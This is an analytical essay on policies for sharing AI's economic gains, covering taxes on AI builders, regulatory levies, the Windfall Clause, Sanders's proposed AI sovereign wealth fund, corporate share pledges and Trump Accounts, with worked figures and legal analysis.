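Jackson and Kanik (2026) ask in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* how a government could ensure that no group of workers loses from AI. They divide workers into three groups. Some, such as customer service agents and routine programmers, compete with AI. Others, such as machine learning engineers, build it. The third group, which includes nurses and managers, benefits from using AI but neither builds it nor competes with it. This group's pay rises in line with national output, so the tax analysis concentrates on the other two.

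Workers who compete with AI cannot be paid more than AI's price, so their pay falls as AI becomes cheaper. The pay of workers who build AI rises faster than output. Suppose both groups are the same size, contribute equally to production, and earn 100 each when companies begin to adopt AI. If only the builders' labour goes into making AI, Jackson and Kanik's formulas give these results.

| AI productivity, compared with the start | Pay of replaceable workers | Pay of AI builders | Tax on builders that restores the others to 100 | Tax on builders that gives both groups equal incomes |
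|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 times | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 times | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 times | 25 | 400 | 19% | 47% |

The tax needed to protect replaceable workers from losses rises and then falls, because the builders' incomes eventually grow so large that a smaller share is enough. Equalizing incomes requires a tax that keeps rising. Retraining some replaceable workers as builders would raise those workers' pay but would not narrow the gap between the two occupations during the transition. With more builders, AI also becomes cheaper to make, which lowers the pay of everyone who still competes with it.

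A company with a monopoly on AI charges more and sells less. Workers whom AI can replace lose less at first, but the economy also grows less, leaving less money to share. Taxing the monopolist's profits alone would not cover these workers' losses in the early years. In one simulation, profits became large enough only when AI was about six times as productive as when companies first adopted it. Until then, the government also had to tax the builders. Ending the monopoly's power over prices left all workers better off after taxes and transfers.

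These taxes look painless partly because the model assumes that people work the same amount whatever the tax rate. Real engineers might retire early or move abroad. The builders in the model also represent other scarce inputs, such as specialised chips, whose owners might gain far more than engineers do. Timing is a serious problem for any plan that relies on AI companies' profits, because workers can lose their incomes before there are large profits to tax.

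### Taxes that pay for regulators

Faivre and Cen argue that taxes on AI could also discourage harmful activity and pay for public oversight. A tax can discourage harm when the government can measure it. For example, a charge on a data centre's water use gives the owner a reason to recycle water. Faivre and Cen doubt that taxes suit discrimination or the loss of privacy, because a tax would suggest that a company may inflict these harms if it pays.

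AI oversight costs little compared with the size of the industry. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology at least $55 million for AI research, including up to $10 million for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institute asked for $73 million for 2027. Jackson and Kanik put investment in AI in the trillions of dollars, and a levy of 0.01% on $1 trillion would raise $100 million. Such a levy has a precedent in the fees that tobacco manufacturers pay to help fund their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration.

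A levy would give regulators steadier funding than annual votes in Congress, as long as the law reserved the money for them. It might also be easier to pass than other AI laws. Under a procedure called budget reconciliation, the Senate can approve taxes by a simple majority, whereas most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. The procedure generally excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so Congress could probably use it to fund safety inspectors but not to give them the power to block a model.

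Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a broader fund, the AI Horizon Fund, in September 2025. In *Kelly Releases AI for America*, his office describes it as a federal fund that leading AI companies would pay into. It would support workers and infrastructure, and Faivre and Cen also list environmental protection among its purposes. Kelly's office justifies the fund with forecasts that 12 million people may need to change jobs by 2030 and that data centres could by then use up to 12% of the country's electricity.

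Kelly calls the fund a partnership between the public, AI companies and the companies that benefit from AI. But *In the News*, from his office, quotes Axios as reporting that technology companies would have to contribute. A compulsory contribution works like a tax, so its effects would depend on how the government calculated each company's share. Contributions based on electricity use would encourage efficient data centres, while contributions based on profits would collect little from a fast-growing company that was still losing money.

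### A promise to give away a windfall

The Windfall Clause, proposed by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would raise money from AI companies through a promise made in advance rather than a tax. It measures a company's profits against gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. An illustrative scale works like income tax brackets.

| Part of the company's annual profit | Share it donates |
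|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of gross world product | 0% |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose gross world product is $100 trillion and a company earns $2 trillion in profit. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion. It donates 1% of the next $900 billion, which is $9 billion, and 20% of the last $1 trillion, which is $200 billion. The total is $209 billion, or about 10% of its profit. A company that earned $500 billion would donate only $4 billion.

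Because the threshold is so high, the money could come very late. AI could put millions of people out of work while several competing companies each earned too little to owe anything. If competition drove prices down far enough, the gains would go to customers and the clause might never take effect.

Announcing a promise before the profits arrive has an economic advantage over a surprise levy, because investors know the terms when they buy the company's shares. Korinek and Lockwood explain that a surprise levy on existing wealth would do less damage than a continuing tax on ordinary investment returns, because nobody can undo investments they have already made. But investors who have seen one surprise levy will expect another.

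It is less clear that anyone could make the company pay. American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other side gave something in return, so a press release would probably not be enough. A signed contract would be stronger, especially one in which several AI companies each promised to donate if the others did. Someone would still need the legal right to sue and the money to do it. The company might also move its best model to an affiliate that had never signed, or spend so much on new data centres that it reported little profit. A company with an income of $2 trillion would also be hard to beat in court and in politics.

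OpenAI's retreat from its limits on investors' profits shows how such a commitment can weaken once the profits seem within reach. A legislature could make the Windfall Clause binding by turning it into law, but the clause would then be a tax, and elected representatives would decide how to spend the money. Under a voluntary promise, the company might make much of that decision itself.

### Countries with no AI company

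Most countries have no company that trains leading models, but their workers could still lose jobs to AI. If an insurer in such a country replaces its clerks with an American AI service, the government loses the taxes on their wages. It can tax whatever the insurer saves, but it usually cannot tax the AI company's profit. Under most tax treaties, a country may tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a fixed place of business there, and selling a service over the internet does not normally count as one.

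Growiec and colleagues note that when AI profits go abroad, inequality at home may look lower because the richest beneficiaries live elsewhere. The country as a whole is still poorer than it would be if its own people owned the AI.

The most practical option is to tax AI services where customers buy them. Many governments outside the United States already require foreign sellers of digital services to collect consumption tax. *Position* similarly argues for token taxes because they raise money where people use AI instead of where companies run it. However, a foreign AI company can raise its prices in response, in which case the country's own residents pay much of the tax. The tax would then replace some lost revenue but capture little of the foreign company's profit.

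Governments have also tried to share the right to tax profits. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan for the largest multinationals, under which the countries where a company's customers live could tax a quarter of its profit above 10% of revenue. If an AI company had revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion, $30 billion would be above the threshold, and those countries could tax $7.5 billion of it. A country with 1% of the sales could tax $75 million, which would raise about $19 million at a 25% rate. A 10% tax on that country's $1 billion of purchases from the company would raise $100 million, though largely from its own residents.

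The plan needs a treaty that has not taken effect, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider tax deal had no force in the United States. Korinek and Lockwood hope that the leading AI countries will coordinate their tax rules to prevent both avoidance and double taxation. However, those countries have a reason to resist sharing revenue, because they host the companies and can tax most of the profits. A windfall pledge could avoid this problem, since a company can donate money in any country without a treaty, but the countries that most needed the money would have little power to enforce the pledge.

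## Public ownership of AI companies

Windfall pledges and taxes on profits bring in money only after a company has earned it. Shares give a government a claim on the company's future earnings, and they gain value as soon as investors expect those earnings. A public wealth fund is a pool of shares and other assets that a state owns for its citizens. People usually call it a sovereign wealth fund when a national government holds it.

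The effects of such a fund depend on how it gets its shares, who votes them, and who receives the returns. Proposals for AI companies differ on all three. Altman has been involved in several of them, while Brad Gerstner, a technology investor, promotes voluntary gifts to children's investment accounts.

| Scheme | Source of the shares | Who votes | Who receives the returns | Position in late 2026 |
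|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Equity Fund (Altman, 2021) | Large companies hand over 2.5% of their value every year | Presumably the citizens who receive shares | Adult citizens, in cash and shares | An idea in an essay |
| Public Wealth Fund (OpenAI, April 2026) | Undecided, perhaps company gifts of 1–5% | Undecided | Citizens, possibly through direct payments | A proposal without agreed funding |
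| Sanders's bill (June 2026) | A tax of half the shares in large AI companies | A federal commission | Americans, through payments and public services | No reported progress beyond a Senate committee |
| Reported 5% stake (July 2026) | Gifts from OpenAI and its rivals | Unknown | Citizens, through yearly dividends | No announced agreement |
| Trump's federal stakes | Purchases, or shares in return for grants and loans | Depends on the deal | The Treasury | 43 deals, but no announced stake in OpenAI or Anthropic |
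| Gifts to children's accounts (Gerstner) | Companies and wealthy donors | Managers of index funds | Each child | Accounts open, with SpaceX shares promised for 2027 |

### Half of every large AI company

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the Senate on 18 June 2026. It would cover companies that take in more than $200 million a year from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations. Chipmakers such as Nvidia would therefore owe the tax alongside OpenAI and Anthropic.

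A company would pay in new shares rather than cash. If it had 100 shares, it would issue another 100 to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company. It would have to do this for every class of share, including the shares with extra votes that some founders hold, so a founder with 60% of the votes would end up with 30%. Sanders describes this as a one-time tax, but whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

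A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and put as many directors on each company's board as its votes allowed. With half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but would need support from other shareholders to pass one. Its goals would be worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, but not high returns. Directors could put these goals ahead of the company's financial interests, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

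Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI businesses from everything else. Without that rule, the public would get half of Google's search engine along with half of its AI laboratory. The bill would also stop companies in other industries from holding an AI company. Amazon would probably have to give up its stake in OpenAI. It committed $50 billion to OpenAI in February, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

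The bill has made little visible progress. In *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), Roll Call judged that it was unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. In August, the legislative tracker BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) listed one sponsor and no action since the day Sanders introduced the bill, when the Senate sent it to the Finance Committee. The bill will expire if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

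### The smaller stakes on offer

The fund Altman proposed in 2021 would have grown slowly. Each yearly transfer of 2.5% would have left a company's other owners with 97.5% of their previous stake. If the fund had kept all its shares, it would have owned 22% of each company after ten years and half after about 27.

Altman has more recently discussed smaller stakes. Fortune (2026) reported that he first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025 and that, after Sanders announced his plan, he told Sanders he also wanted the public to own part of the AI companies but could not support 50%. People in the industry were talking about 1–5%.

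In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, about what the 2021 tax would have taken from it in two years. According to Tom's Hardware, Altman proposed that every leading American developer contribute the same share to a fund like Alaska's (*OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*). A source told Axios that the talks were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). A week later Altman complained of inaccuracies in the reports, according to Fortune (2026). In *Silicon Valley Socialism* (2026), the blogger Cameron cites a later claim that Altman had privately rejected the plan.

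Trump told reporters in June that a public stake in AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", as Axios' *Trump* (2026) reported. By October he said only that he might do it. In late November he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to buy into Nvidia, but Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* (2026) reported no decision or earlier talks.

The Trump administration has bought stakes in many other companies. Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies* counts 43 deals in Trump's second term, at a cost of around $30 billion. The largest in the chip industry was the $8.9 billion purchase of 9.9% of Intel. The government paid with money it had already set aside for Intel under other programmes, and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Patrick Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds, explains in *16 Nobel laureates just warned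 AI could displace workers* (2026) that income from such stakes returns to the government with no set purpose. Laid-off workers would therefore receive none of it unless Congress decided otherwise.

Gerstner's approach involves no government ownership. He was the driving force behind Trump Accounts, investment accounts for American children, and predicted more than $100 billion in private commitments within a year, according to Fox Business' *Corporate America backs Trump Accounts*. That would be roughly $1,400 per child. In October, Elon Musk promised every child in America one share in SpaceX, which has merged with xAI. IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Thanks Elon Musk for His 'Incredible Generosity'* (2026) valued the gift at about $10.5 billion. But the accounts generally have to hold broad index funds, so someone may need to sell the SpaceX shares first.

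Musk's promised gift may not reach every child. CBS News, in *We Ask the Inventor of Trump Accounts*, described it as a promise to children with active accounts and reported that nearly 90% of parents had not signed up. If only a tenth of children qualified, the gift would be worth about $1 billion.

The day before Musk's pledge, Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholder approval (*Investing in the public benefit*, 2026). Its board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a baseline. If each rise is measured from the previous one, quadrupling in value would pass three steps, and the fund could reach 11%. The money might go to charities or directly to groups of people, such as workers displaced by AI.

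Anthropic would own this fund, so it is closer to a corporate foundation than to public ownership. Sultan and Shah's *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* noted when the fund was announced that Anthropic had not yet disclosed the baseline or how it would govern the fund. Mother Jones' *One SpaceX share per child* (2026) dismisses both Musk's and Anthropic's pledges as a distraction from the lack of regulation. The criticism is fair if either company offers shares instead of accepting rules, but the money would be just as useful to the people who receive it.

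### What a fund could pay each person

Sanders's office estimates his fund would be worth $7 trillion, which implies that the AI businesses it covers are worth about $14 trillion in total. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the office says a 5% payout could give everyone more than $1,000. The payment would be yearly, although Reason's headline, *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026), describes it as monthly.

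A more cautious fund might spend 3%, the share of its oil fund that Norway's government aims to spend in a normal year. The yearly payment per person depends on the size of the stake, the share price and the percentage paid out, as shown below for a population of 340 million.

| What the fund owns | Value | 5% payout | 3% payout | 0.5% payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the large AI companies, on Sanders's estimate | $7 trillion | $1,030 | $620 | $103 |
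| The same shares after prices halve | $3.5 trillion | $515 | $310 | $51 |
| 5% of OpenAI, at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $9 | $6 | $1 |
| 5% of OpenAI and of Anthropic, with Anthropic at $2 trillion | $162.5 billion | $24 | $14 | $2 |

OpenAI raised money at a $1.25 trillion valuation in November, and Mother Jones gives a valuation of up to $2 trillion for Anthropic's planned stock market listing. Even 5% stakes in both companies would not buy each person a week's groceries. A gift of that size might help establish the principle of public ownership, but it would have to grow enormously before anyone could live on it.

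The 0.5% column is close to what technology companies pay in dividends. Sanders told reporters that the money for his fund's payments would come from dividends, and acknowledged that many AI companies were not profitable, according to Roll Call. Cameron calculates that a 5% dividend is about ten times the usual rate for technology companies, which prefer to reinvest their profits. The companies' other owners would also receive a share of any dividend, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion.

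If dividends fell short, the fund could sell shares, but the bill bars any payment that would require a sale. A fund that sold 5% of its holding every year would also own only about 30% of each company after ten years. Cameron concludes that the government can use its shares to control the companies or to pay the public, but cannot keep doing both. That conclusion is too strong, because a mature, profitable company can pay large dividends without any shareholder giving up a vote. But the trade-off is a serious problem for the next few years, when the companies want to spend every dollar on chips and data centres.

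Altman's 2021 scheme handles the problem better because citizens would receive some of the shares directly and could sell them when they needed money. A yearly transfer of 2.5% from companies worth $14 trillion would be worth $350 billion, the same as the 5% payout from Sanders's fund. Many people would presumably sell immediately, leaving them with cash but little lasting ownership.

None of these payments would replace wages. American workers earned almost $12 trillion in 2024, according to Prospect, so the $350 billion from Sanders's fund is about 3% of their pay. If AI eliminated a tenth of all wages, the fund would cover less than a third of the loss, even if Congress gave the money only to people who had lost wages.

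### Norway and Alaska began with oil money

Sanders points to Norway and Alaska as evidence that public wealth funds work. Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest petroleum revenue. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Prospect. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,600 per American.

Alaska has saved oil revenue in its Permanent Fund since 1976, and the fund now holds $91 billion. It has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, but the amount varies widely, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Schena explains that the fund also helps pay for the state budget, so the dividend competes with schools and roads for money. Under Sanders's bill, payments to households would compete with services in the same way, since Congress would decide each year how to divide the money between them.

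Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that Norway and Alaska invested revenue from resources that their governments already owned or controlled (quoted in Leddy, *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*). Even if AI is also a public resource, as Sanders argues, his fund would operate quite differently from theirs.

Norway receives oil revenue as cash and uses it to buy shares in thousands of companies around the world, which makes the country less dependent on a single industry. An AI fund would do the reverse by tying public money to one industry that already dominates the American stock market. Norway's fund also invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares, so it doesn't control companies or own the ones that Norwegian officials regulate. The success of these funds shows that a government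 can manage a large portfolio honestly for decades, but it is little evidence of what happens when a government owns half of its most important companies.

Other governments can buy AI shares on the open market. Nairametrics reports that Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, put $3 billion into xAI, and that investors from the United Arab Emirates joined OpenAI's latest funding round. Schena lists Canada, Britain and South Korea among the countries that have begun to include AI-focused funds in their plans. But a buyer pays for the growth the market already expects, and comes out ahead only if AI companies exceed those expectations. The shares still give the country some insurance, because they would probably rise if AI proved far more profitable than expected.

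### Investing with borrowed money

In February 2025 Trump ordered his officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. Economists on the left and right objected that the government runs a deficit and would have to borrow whatever it invested. This is a good objection to buying shares, but it has less force against acquiring them through a tax or a gift, since neither requires the Treasury to spend cash.

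Keeping the shares still has a cost. A government that received $100 billion in shares could sell them and borrow $100 billion less. At an interest rate of 4%, it would save $4 billion a year, so keeping the shares makes financial sense only if they return more than 4% a year. Shares have usually returned more than government bonds over long periods, but shares in a few AI companies may not.

The federal stake in Intel illustrates the risk. The government's $8.9 billion investment rose to $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion within a few weeks, Mint reports. If a fund held half of both the chipmakers and their customers, a collapse in demand for AI would hit many of its holdings at once, because Nvidia invests in companies that buy its chips. Investors were already growing wary in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI cut the target for its funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion,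 according to The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly lowers funding round target to USD 20 bln*.

Sanders's office answers that the companies, not the federal government, would bear any losses. The Treasury would have paid nothing for the shares, and the bill would forbid the fund from bailing out AI companies. But the fund would own half of each company, so it would bear half of any fall in value, and people who had come to rely on its payments would be affected.

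A better defence of concentrating a fund in AI shares is that it can serve as insurance. If AI replaces many workers and its owners become very rich, the fund pays out the most when people most need the money. If the companies fail because AI disappoints, the fund loses value, but most people still have jobs. A broad index fund would give less protection against losing work to AI. The insurance fails if AI takes the jobs while competition keeps AI companies' profits low. A fund could guard against this by also holding shares in the banks, insurers and retailers that would save money by using AI.

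### Who would still invest?

The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, argues that putting the federal government in the boardroom would slow innovation. Other critics told The Center Square that the tax would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. Sanders's bill includes rules meant to keep that work in the country. A company that moved its headquarters overseas would generally still owe the tax if its old shareholders still owned more than half of it, or if its managers stayed in the United States and it kept significant business there. These rules would not stop engineers from starting a new company in another country.

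The bill's rule on new shares is more damaging than its tax on existing shares, which cannot undo past investment. Suppose the fund owns half of a company worth $200 billion, and private shareholders own the rest. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to pay for a data centre, and must give the fund an equal number for free. If the data centre is worth exactly what it cost, the company is now worth $210 billion. The fund has $105 billion, the new investors have $10 billion, and the original private shareholders have $95 billion, $5 billion less than before. The original private shareholders break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

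The penalty disappears if the company borrows the money or uses its own profits, because the fund then bears half the cost. But leading AI companies rely heavily on new investors, and OpenAI raised $122 billion from them in March 2026 alone. The rule protects the public from dilution, but it would make sense to let the fund buy its half of the new shares at the same price as other investors, or accept a smaller percentage of the company.

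Start-ups would owe half their shares once their AI receipts passed $200 million a year. Investors would know this from the start and pay less for a stake. Some companies might deliberately stay below the limit or sell themselves before reaching it.

Smaller transfers would do less damage. A single gift of 5% would cost shareholders about as much as a volatile technology share can lose on a bad day. Altman's yearly 2.5% would take about a third of the return of an investor earning 8% a year, leaving about 5.3%. But it would apply to all large companies, so investors would have less reason to avoid AI in particular.

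### Can Congress take half a company?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation. Courts rarely treat taxes as takings, and the bill's drafters call the levy an excise, or a tax on an activity. That label also matters because the Constitution requires any "direct" tax other than an income tax to be divided among the states by population. A tax on simply owning property is probably direct, and dividing one on AI companies by population would be absurd because nearly all of them are in a few states.

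Supporters of Sanders's tax can cite *Flint v. Stone Tracy* (1911), in which the Supreme Court upheld a federal tax on doing business as a corporation, though that tax was a small percentage of income. Opponents can cite *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Court ruled that the government could not make raisin growers hand over part of their crop without paying for it. Sanders's tax would also transfer something other than money, and control of the companies would go with it. But the companies would issue new shares, not hand over shares that anyone already owned. No court has ruled on a tax like this, and judges are more likely to call it a taking if the stake is larger.

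Donations avoid most of these problems but raise others. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration would probably still need permission from Congress to hold the shares, or would have to route them through a government-affiliated body. DeHaven adds that no president can create a formal fund by executive order. A gift also may not be entirely voluntary if the company is waiting for the government to approve its next model. The reports of OpenAI's 5% offer came days after the US government delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model.

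### Politicians with votes in the boardroom

Public ownership also gives politicians a way to influence companies. They could press an AI company to build a data centre in a marginal district, hire an ally, or change how its chatbot answers questions about the president. The risk is greater than in most industries because people increasingly get their information from AI systems.

Under Sanders's bill, no more than four of the seven commissioners could belong to the same party, and the commissioners would have to publish their votes every quarter. They could not own AI shares, work for an AI company for five years after leaving, or use their votes to coordinate competing companies. The president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

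These protections are weaker than they appear. The summary from Sanders's office describes the lists of candidates as bipartisan, but under the bill the Senate majority leader would draw up four of them and the Speaker of the House the other three. For five of the seven seats, they would have to consult a senior member of the opposing party, but they could ignore the advice. A party that controlled both chambers would choose every candidate. In recent years, the Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal, so a president might be able to replace the commissioners at will.

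A fund could avoid most political interference by holding shares without votes, or by promising to vote as the other shareholders do. Anyone who mainly wants the public to receive money from AI should prefer one of these arrangements. Sanders does not, because he wants the public to be able to reject harmful developments. Cameron replies that a government can regulate AI companies without owning them. Sanders could answer that directors learn about a dangerous project while it can still be changed, whereas a regulator may hear of it only when the company applies for approval.

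### When the regulator owns the company

Public ownership would give the government a financial interest in the companies whose products it had to judge. If safety officials were considering a delay that would reduce OpenAI's value by 10%, or $125 billion, the government would stand to lose $6.25 billion with a 5% stake and $62.5 billion with a 50% stake. DeHaven argues that the government cannot stay neutral when it also buys from, taxes and investigates these companies.

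The government already has a financial interest in AI companies' success, since it collects 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% stake would raise its total share of a company's profits modestly, to about 25%. A 50% stake would raise it to about 60%, so the government would gain more from the company's success than all the private shareholders combined.

Such conflicts already exist. Mint reports that, under a January 2026 rule, the government must receive part of the proceeds when it lets companies sell certain AI chips to China. The same government decides whether those sales endanger national security. IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026) raises the concern that owning part of Nvidia would give the government a further reason to approve them. Ownership could also distort competition. Prospect suggests that Altman might consider 5% of OpenAI a bargain if it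 encouraged Washington to ban Chinese rivals.

Prospect also cites Norway, which still licenses oil and gas projects in the Arctic despite its environmental ambitions. The example is only partly relevant, because Norway's fund owns foreign shares and does not depend on any single Norwegian oil project. Norway's interest in drilling comes from its oil taxes and its majority stake in the oil company Equinor. The example therefore supports a wider warning that a state can become attached to any industry that brings in a lot of money, whether through shares or taxes.

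Separating the fund from the safety agency would help, especially if the agency's budget did not depend on AI profits. The fund could also hold a small non-voting stake and invest the rest in other industries. But the president and Congress would still oversee both bodies, and voters would receive the payments. Under Sanders's plan, a safety decision that lowered the value of AI companies by a tenth would cut a family of four's yearly payment by about $400.

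## Cash, capital accounts or public services

With a public fund, the state owns the shares. Governments could also pass AI's gains on to people as regular cash payments, shares they own themselves, free services or computing power. Someone who never finds another job might depend on one of these for decades, so it matters who controls the source of the support, whether the person can sell or lose it, and who can take it away.

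A universal basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no means test or work requirement. Recipients decide how to use the money, but the government controls the taxes that fund it and can change the amount. A payment set as a share of national output grows with the economy. Trammell and Ho remark that "universal high income" might be a better name if output grew explosively.

Universal basic capital gives each person income-producing assets, usually shares. Owners receive the dividends and can sell the assets unless the law forbids it. They can also lose them all to bad investments or fraud.

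Under universal basic services, the government provides necessities free of charge. These could include food and housing, which even the Nordic welfare states do not give everyone. Recipients cannot sell their access to a service such as a clinic, but they lose it if the government closes the clinic.

In a podcast interview in May 2024, Altman suggested giving everyone a slice of the computing power behind a future model, to use, resell or donate. The data centre's owner could cut recipients off. The size of the grant is also hard to define. If it were a fixed quantity of computing worth $24,000 in the first year, and the price of computing halved every year, it would be worth $750 after five years. A fixed share of all computing would probably hold its value better, but it would resemble a stake in a data centre without a shareholder's legal rights.

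### One household under each scheme

Suppose a couple with two children have both lost their jobs to AI, and each scheme gives the family $24,000 a year, or $1,000 a month per adult. To get that much from capital, they would need to own $600,000 in shares and live on 4% of the shares' value each year.

| Scheme | Share prices fall by half | A hostile government takes office | The couple sell everything at once |
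|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | The payment continues unless lower tax revenue forces a cut | It can stop the payment by changing a law | They have nothing to sell, if the law stops them from borrowing against future payments |
| Dividend from a state fund | The dividend may fall | It can spend the money on something else | They have nothing to sell |
| Their own shares | They have $300,000, and 4% of that is $12,000 | It has to tax, freeze or seize their property | They get $600,000 once and no income afterwards |
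| Basic services | They keep their home and clinic while the budget lasts | It can evict them or let the services decay | They have nothing to sell |
| Computing grant | They can still use it, but buyers may pay less | It can order the data centre to cut them off | They lose this year's grant, or every future grant if they can sell the right itself |

In a crash, a government can borrow to keep paying a basic income or running a clinic, but the couple with shares have to manage alone. If they keep spending $24,000 a year, they take out 8% of their reduced holding annually and may run out of money before prices recover.

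Citizens who own shares themselves are better protected against a hostile government, but only while they keep those shares. People sell all their shares for understandable reasons, such as debt or illness. Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the early 1990s, and many sold them cheaply or handed them to investment funds that collapsed. Ownership of the country's industry soon became highly concentrated.

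### Does owning the capital make people safer?

Trammell and Ho rank the schemes by how much control they give people over the capital that produces the income. They place a basic income near the bottom, because citizens' only control comes from voting for politicians who tax and regulate companies. A state fund also gives the public a shareholder's votes, and its dividends keep coming if a company moves abroad. People who own shares directly receive those dividends without relying on the state to pass them on. The top-ranked scheme would have each citizen own valuable equipment with a "kill switch" that could shut it down or destroy it.

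Trammell and Ho suggest that democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because owners needed workers, who could stop production by refusing to work. People living on transfers have no work to withhold. The switch is meant to give them similar leverage by letting them turn off some of the machines.

The ranking is most convincing when a company moves abroad, since its old government may struggle to tax it while its shareholders still get paid. It is less convincing when the government itself is hostile. Seizing property is usually slower and more conspicuous than cutting a benefit, and it would frighten other investors. But shareholders still rely on the state's courts to enforce their ownership, and a government that could cancel a basic income could also tax dividends at 100%.

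Small shareholders also have little say in how companies behave. A fund with 10% of the votes can get a meeting with the company's chief executive, while millions of people with a few shares each probably can't. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that an active, democratically run state fund might give citizens more control than scattered private holdings.

The right to sell creates a further difficulty. If people can sell freely, the shares may end up with the rich again. If they can't, they have less control over their own property and can't use it to raise money in an emergency. Letting people spend their dividends and sell a small part of the holding each year would be a reasonable compromise.

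Trammell and Ho offer the kill switch mainly as an illustration and warn that it would carry immense risks. If 200 million people had switches and one in 100,000 used theirs maliciously, 2,000 machines would stop. The switch is also a weaker weapon than a strike for anyone who lives on what the machine earns, because strikers can go back to work but someone who destroys a turbine loses the income from it.

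A government could instead pay cash and let people buy capital if they want it. Trammell and Ho give three reasons it might hand out capital directly. People may save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership could let the rich dominate politics, which would harm even those who chose not to buy shares. And a large public fund can make investments that small savers can't, such as buying into private companies.

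### An account for every American child

The United States has begun to give children capital through Trump Accounts, a form of individual retirement account that Congress created in July 2025. Under the rules described in the IRS's *Notice of intent to issue regulations with respect to section 530A* (2025), the government deposits $1,000 for each American citizen born from 2025 to 2028, if an adult applies for the money. Relatives, friends and employers can together add up to $5,000 a year until the year the child turns 18. Gifts that governments and charities make to whole groups of children don't count towards that limit.

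Nobody can normally withdraw money before the year the child turns 18. After that, the owner generally owes income tax on withdrawals and may owe an extra 10% tax before age 59½, with exceptions for purposes such as university or a first home. The extra tax discourages an 18-year-old from cashing out the whole account at once but doesn't prevent it.

Until then, the money generally has to stay in funds that track an index of mainly American shares, charge no more than 0.1% a year and don't use borrowing to magnify returns. The law also excludes any index that covers a single industry, according to the IRS's *Guidance on Eligible Investments for Trump Accounts* (2026), so a child's account cannot hold a fund made up only of AI companies.

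The Treasury no longer waits for parents to sign up. Scripps News' *More than 60 million children set for automatic enrollment in Trump accounts* reported the Treasury's announcement that it would open the accounts automatically, and it did so on 1 October 2026. An adult must still claim the account before the family can use it, and must apply separately for the $1,000, according to Fox 5 DC's *Trump Accounts*. The families least likely to deal with the tax system could therefore miss the deposit.

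By late October the accounts had received more than $4.5 billion, according to Mint's *Trump thanks ‘legendary’ friend Elon Musk for pledging SpaceX shares*. Philanthropists had given $2.6 billion of this and the government $1.3 billion, enough for 1.3 million deposits of $1,000. About 3.6 million children are born in the United States each year, so only around a fifth of those eligible for the deposit had received it.

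The accounts could also widen the gap between rich and poor children. If shares return 5% a year after inflation, the government's $1,000 would grow to about $2,400 in 18 years. A child whose parents also contribute the maximum each year would have about $143,000.

### Extending the accounts to adults

Anthropic wants to make the accounts permanent and open them to adults. Young people entering the workforce and workers in the occupations most exposed to AI would come first, and eventually every working-age adult would have an account. Owners could withdraw money to retrain, move, or pay for a professional qualification. Governments would fund the accounts in more ways, including with shares in AI companies.

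Anthropic doesn't say how large the deposits should be. The table shows what a single deposit of $1,000 would be worth, in today's prices, at several rates of return. A return of 15% a year would require a boom lasting three decades.

| Yearly return after inflation | After 5 years | After 30 years | Yearly income from the 30-year sum, at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | $1,159 | $2,427 | $97 |
| 5% | $1,276 | $4,322 | $173 |
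| 7% | $1,403 | $7,612 | $304 |
| 15% | $2,011 | $66,212 | $2,648 |

Someone who received $1,000 at 25 and lost her job at 30 would have roughly a week's pay in her account. Even after 30 years, the deposit would produce very little income unless returns were extraordinary. Anthropic concedes that the accounts grow slowly and cannot make up for permanent job losses that come soon, so it wants governments to combine them with income support.

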